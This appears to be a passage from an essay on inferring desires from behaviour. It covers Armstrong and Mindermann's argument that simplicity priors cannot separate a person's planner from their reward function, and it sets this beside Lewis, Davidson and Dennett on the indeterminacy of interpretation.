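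In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) adds whether an experience feels good or bad to the facts we start from. This could help with reversed desires. If eating feels good to the woman, that is a reason to say she likes food rather than dislikes it, whatever her planner does. A functionalist would still have to explain, in terms of causes and effects, what makes a feeling good. Other proposals require beliefs and desires to be natural kinds, or appeal to the biological function of the states involved.

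### The shortest description

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. If this worked for beliefs and desires, we might not need special principles about people. Armstrong and Mindermann examined the idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They again assumed that we know only a person's policy, π.

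Their proof shows that the degenerate pairs, such as the planner that ignores its reward function, are nearly as simple as any pair can be:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π.
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now outputs π.
3. Add an instruction that turns π into a degenerate pair. For example, it could output the planner that always returns π, together with a reward function of 0.

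If the added instructions have a total length of at most c, the degenerate pair is at most c longer than the shortest pair of all. The same reasoning applies to the greedy pair and its negative. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) only requires adding an instruction that reverses both parts, so these two pairs also differ in length by at most c. A program describing a brain's policy would presumably be enormous, and c would be tiny by comparison.

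The result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express these extra instructions briefly, and they admit that the result fails in some other languages. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the reading we prefer and every other reading needs a vast program. Translating from one language to another adds only a fixed length to a program, but that length can be as large as we like, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a gap in the argument, but it offers little hope of finding out what people want, because we would have to know which reading was correct to design a language that favours it.

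Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner still does well if we also count how long a program takes to run. If we limit only the planner's complexity, we still allow the greedy pair, whose planner is very simple. If we limit only the reward function's complexity, we allow the indifferent pair. We could require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, but we could then meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and the other in the rest.

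Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reading we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, a reasonable reading has to specify exactly how strong each of a person's biases is, and why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Second, it reflects many choices that could have gone differently, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer desires from behaviour.

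These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture needs it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. A person's policy is complex too, and perhaps the shortest way to describe everything she would do is to describe what she wants and how she goes about getting it. In that case, the reasonable pair would be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain the same description. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that a reasonable pair also tells us when she is making a mistake, which we can't read off her policy. But a short program can determine many things that its output doesn't, so this doesn't prove that the reasonable pair is longer.

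The commenter on *Learning human preferences* who brought up ice hockey supports this possibility. A program with reusable parts is shorter than one that repeats the same code, and a description of a match is shorter if it mentions what the teams are trying to do, because most of the description still holds when they change ends. This is a good reason to expect any short account of human behaviour to include goals. But the commenter concedes that the division that gives the shortest account is probably not the one that best separates preferences from everything else. The teams' movements also don't show that they want to win, because a team that wanted to lose but always acted against its wishes would turn round in the same way when the ends changed.

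Simplicity might still favour the hypothesis that the team wants to win, because the alternative takes a few more symbols to describe. If we halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description, a difference of ten bits makes the shorter one 1,024 times as likely. But which one is shorter depends on whether the language has a basic instruction for choosing the best option or for choosing the worst, so our conclusion about what the team wants would depend on our notation.

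Knowing the mechanism doesn't remove the problem. *Learning human preferences* points out that we can describe an agent more simply if we count nearly all of it as the action selector, because we then don't have to specify where its beliefs end and its preferences begin.

### Three views of the remaining choice

Lewis was confident that two very different readings would never both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints permitted this, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints". That is reasonable if common sense contains principles that nobody has written down yet, and Lewis thought he might have missed some. But it also means that no such proof could change his mind. If we accept a new principle only because it rules out an unwanted reading, we have no independent reason to think it is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

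In the postscripts, Lewis allowed that several schemes might tie for best, in which case Karl's attitudes would be indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. We could then attribute to him only what all the schemes agree on, or everything that any of them assigns. If the plain and self-defeating readings of the device tied, then on the first option it would believe that the food is on the left but neither like nor dislike food. On the second, it would both like and dislike food.

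The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett were less troubled by such ties between interpretations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the debate back to W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no single correct way to translate a language. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to measurements of temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett thought we attribute beliefs and desires to people to predict what they will do. If two attributions work equally well, he thought, there may be no deeper fact about which is right.

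Indeterminacy seems harmless when two readings differ only as two scales of measurement do. It is harder to call harmless if a patient wants an operation on one reading and wants to avoid it on the other, because a doctor can't respect both desires. Davidson and Dennett would probably reply that only one reading makes the patient rational. Both assume a good deal of rationality, so the remaining indeterminacy may be harmless only because their principles have already excluded the harmful kind.

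Armstrong and Mindermann think we can't avoid *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as planning well that we can't derive from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't infer how things ought to be from how they are. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

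These shared assumptions sound much like Lewis's common-sense principles. But Lewis thought his principles define belief and desire, so that someone who rejected them would no longer be talking about beliefs and desires. For Armstrong and Mindermann, someone who rejected the assumptions could still know everything about how a person behaves.

In one of their examples, an outsider can change what a person pursues by manipulation, drugs or brain surgery. Her policy covers what she would do with or without this treatment. We could say that she is rational throughout and the treatment gives her new desires, or that her desires stay the same and she no longer acts on them after the treatment. Both accounts fit her policy, but only on the second has the outsider made her act against her own wishes.
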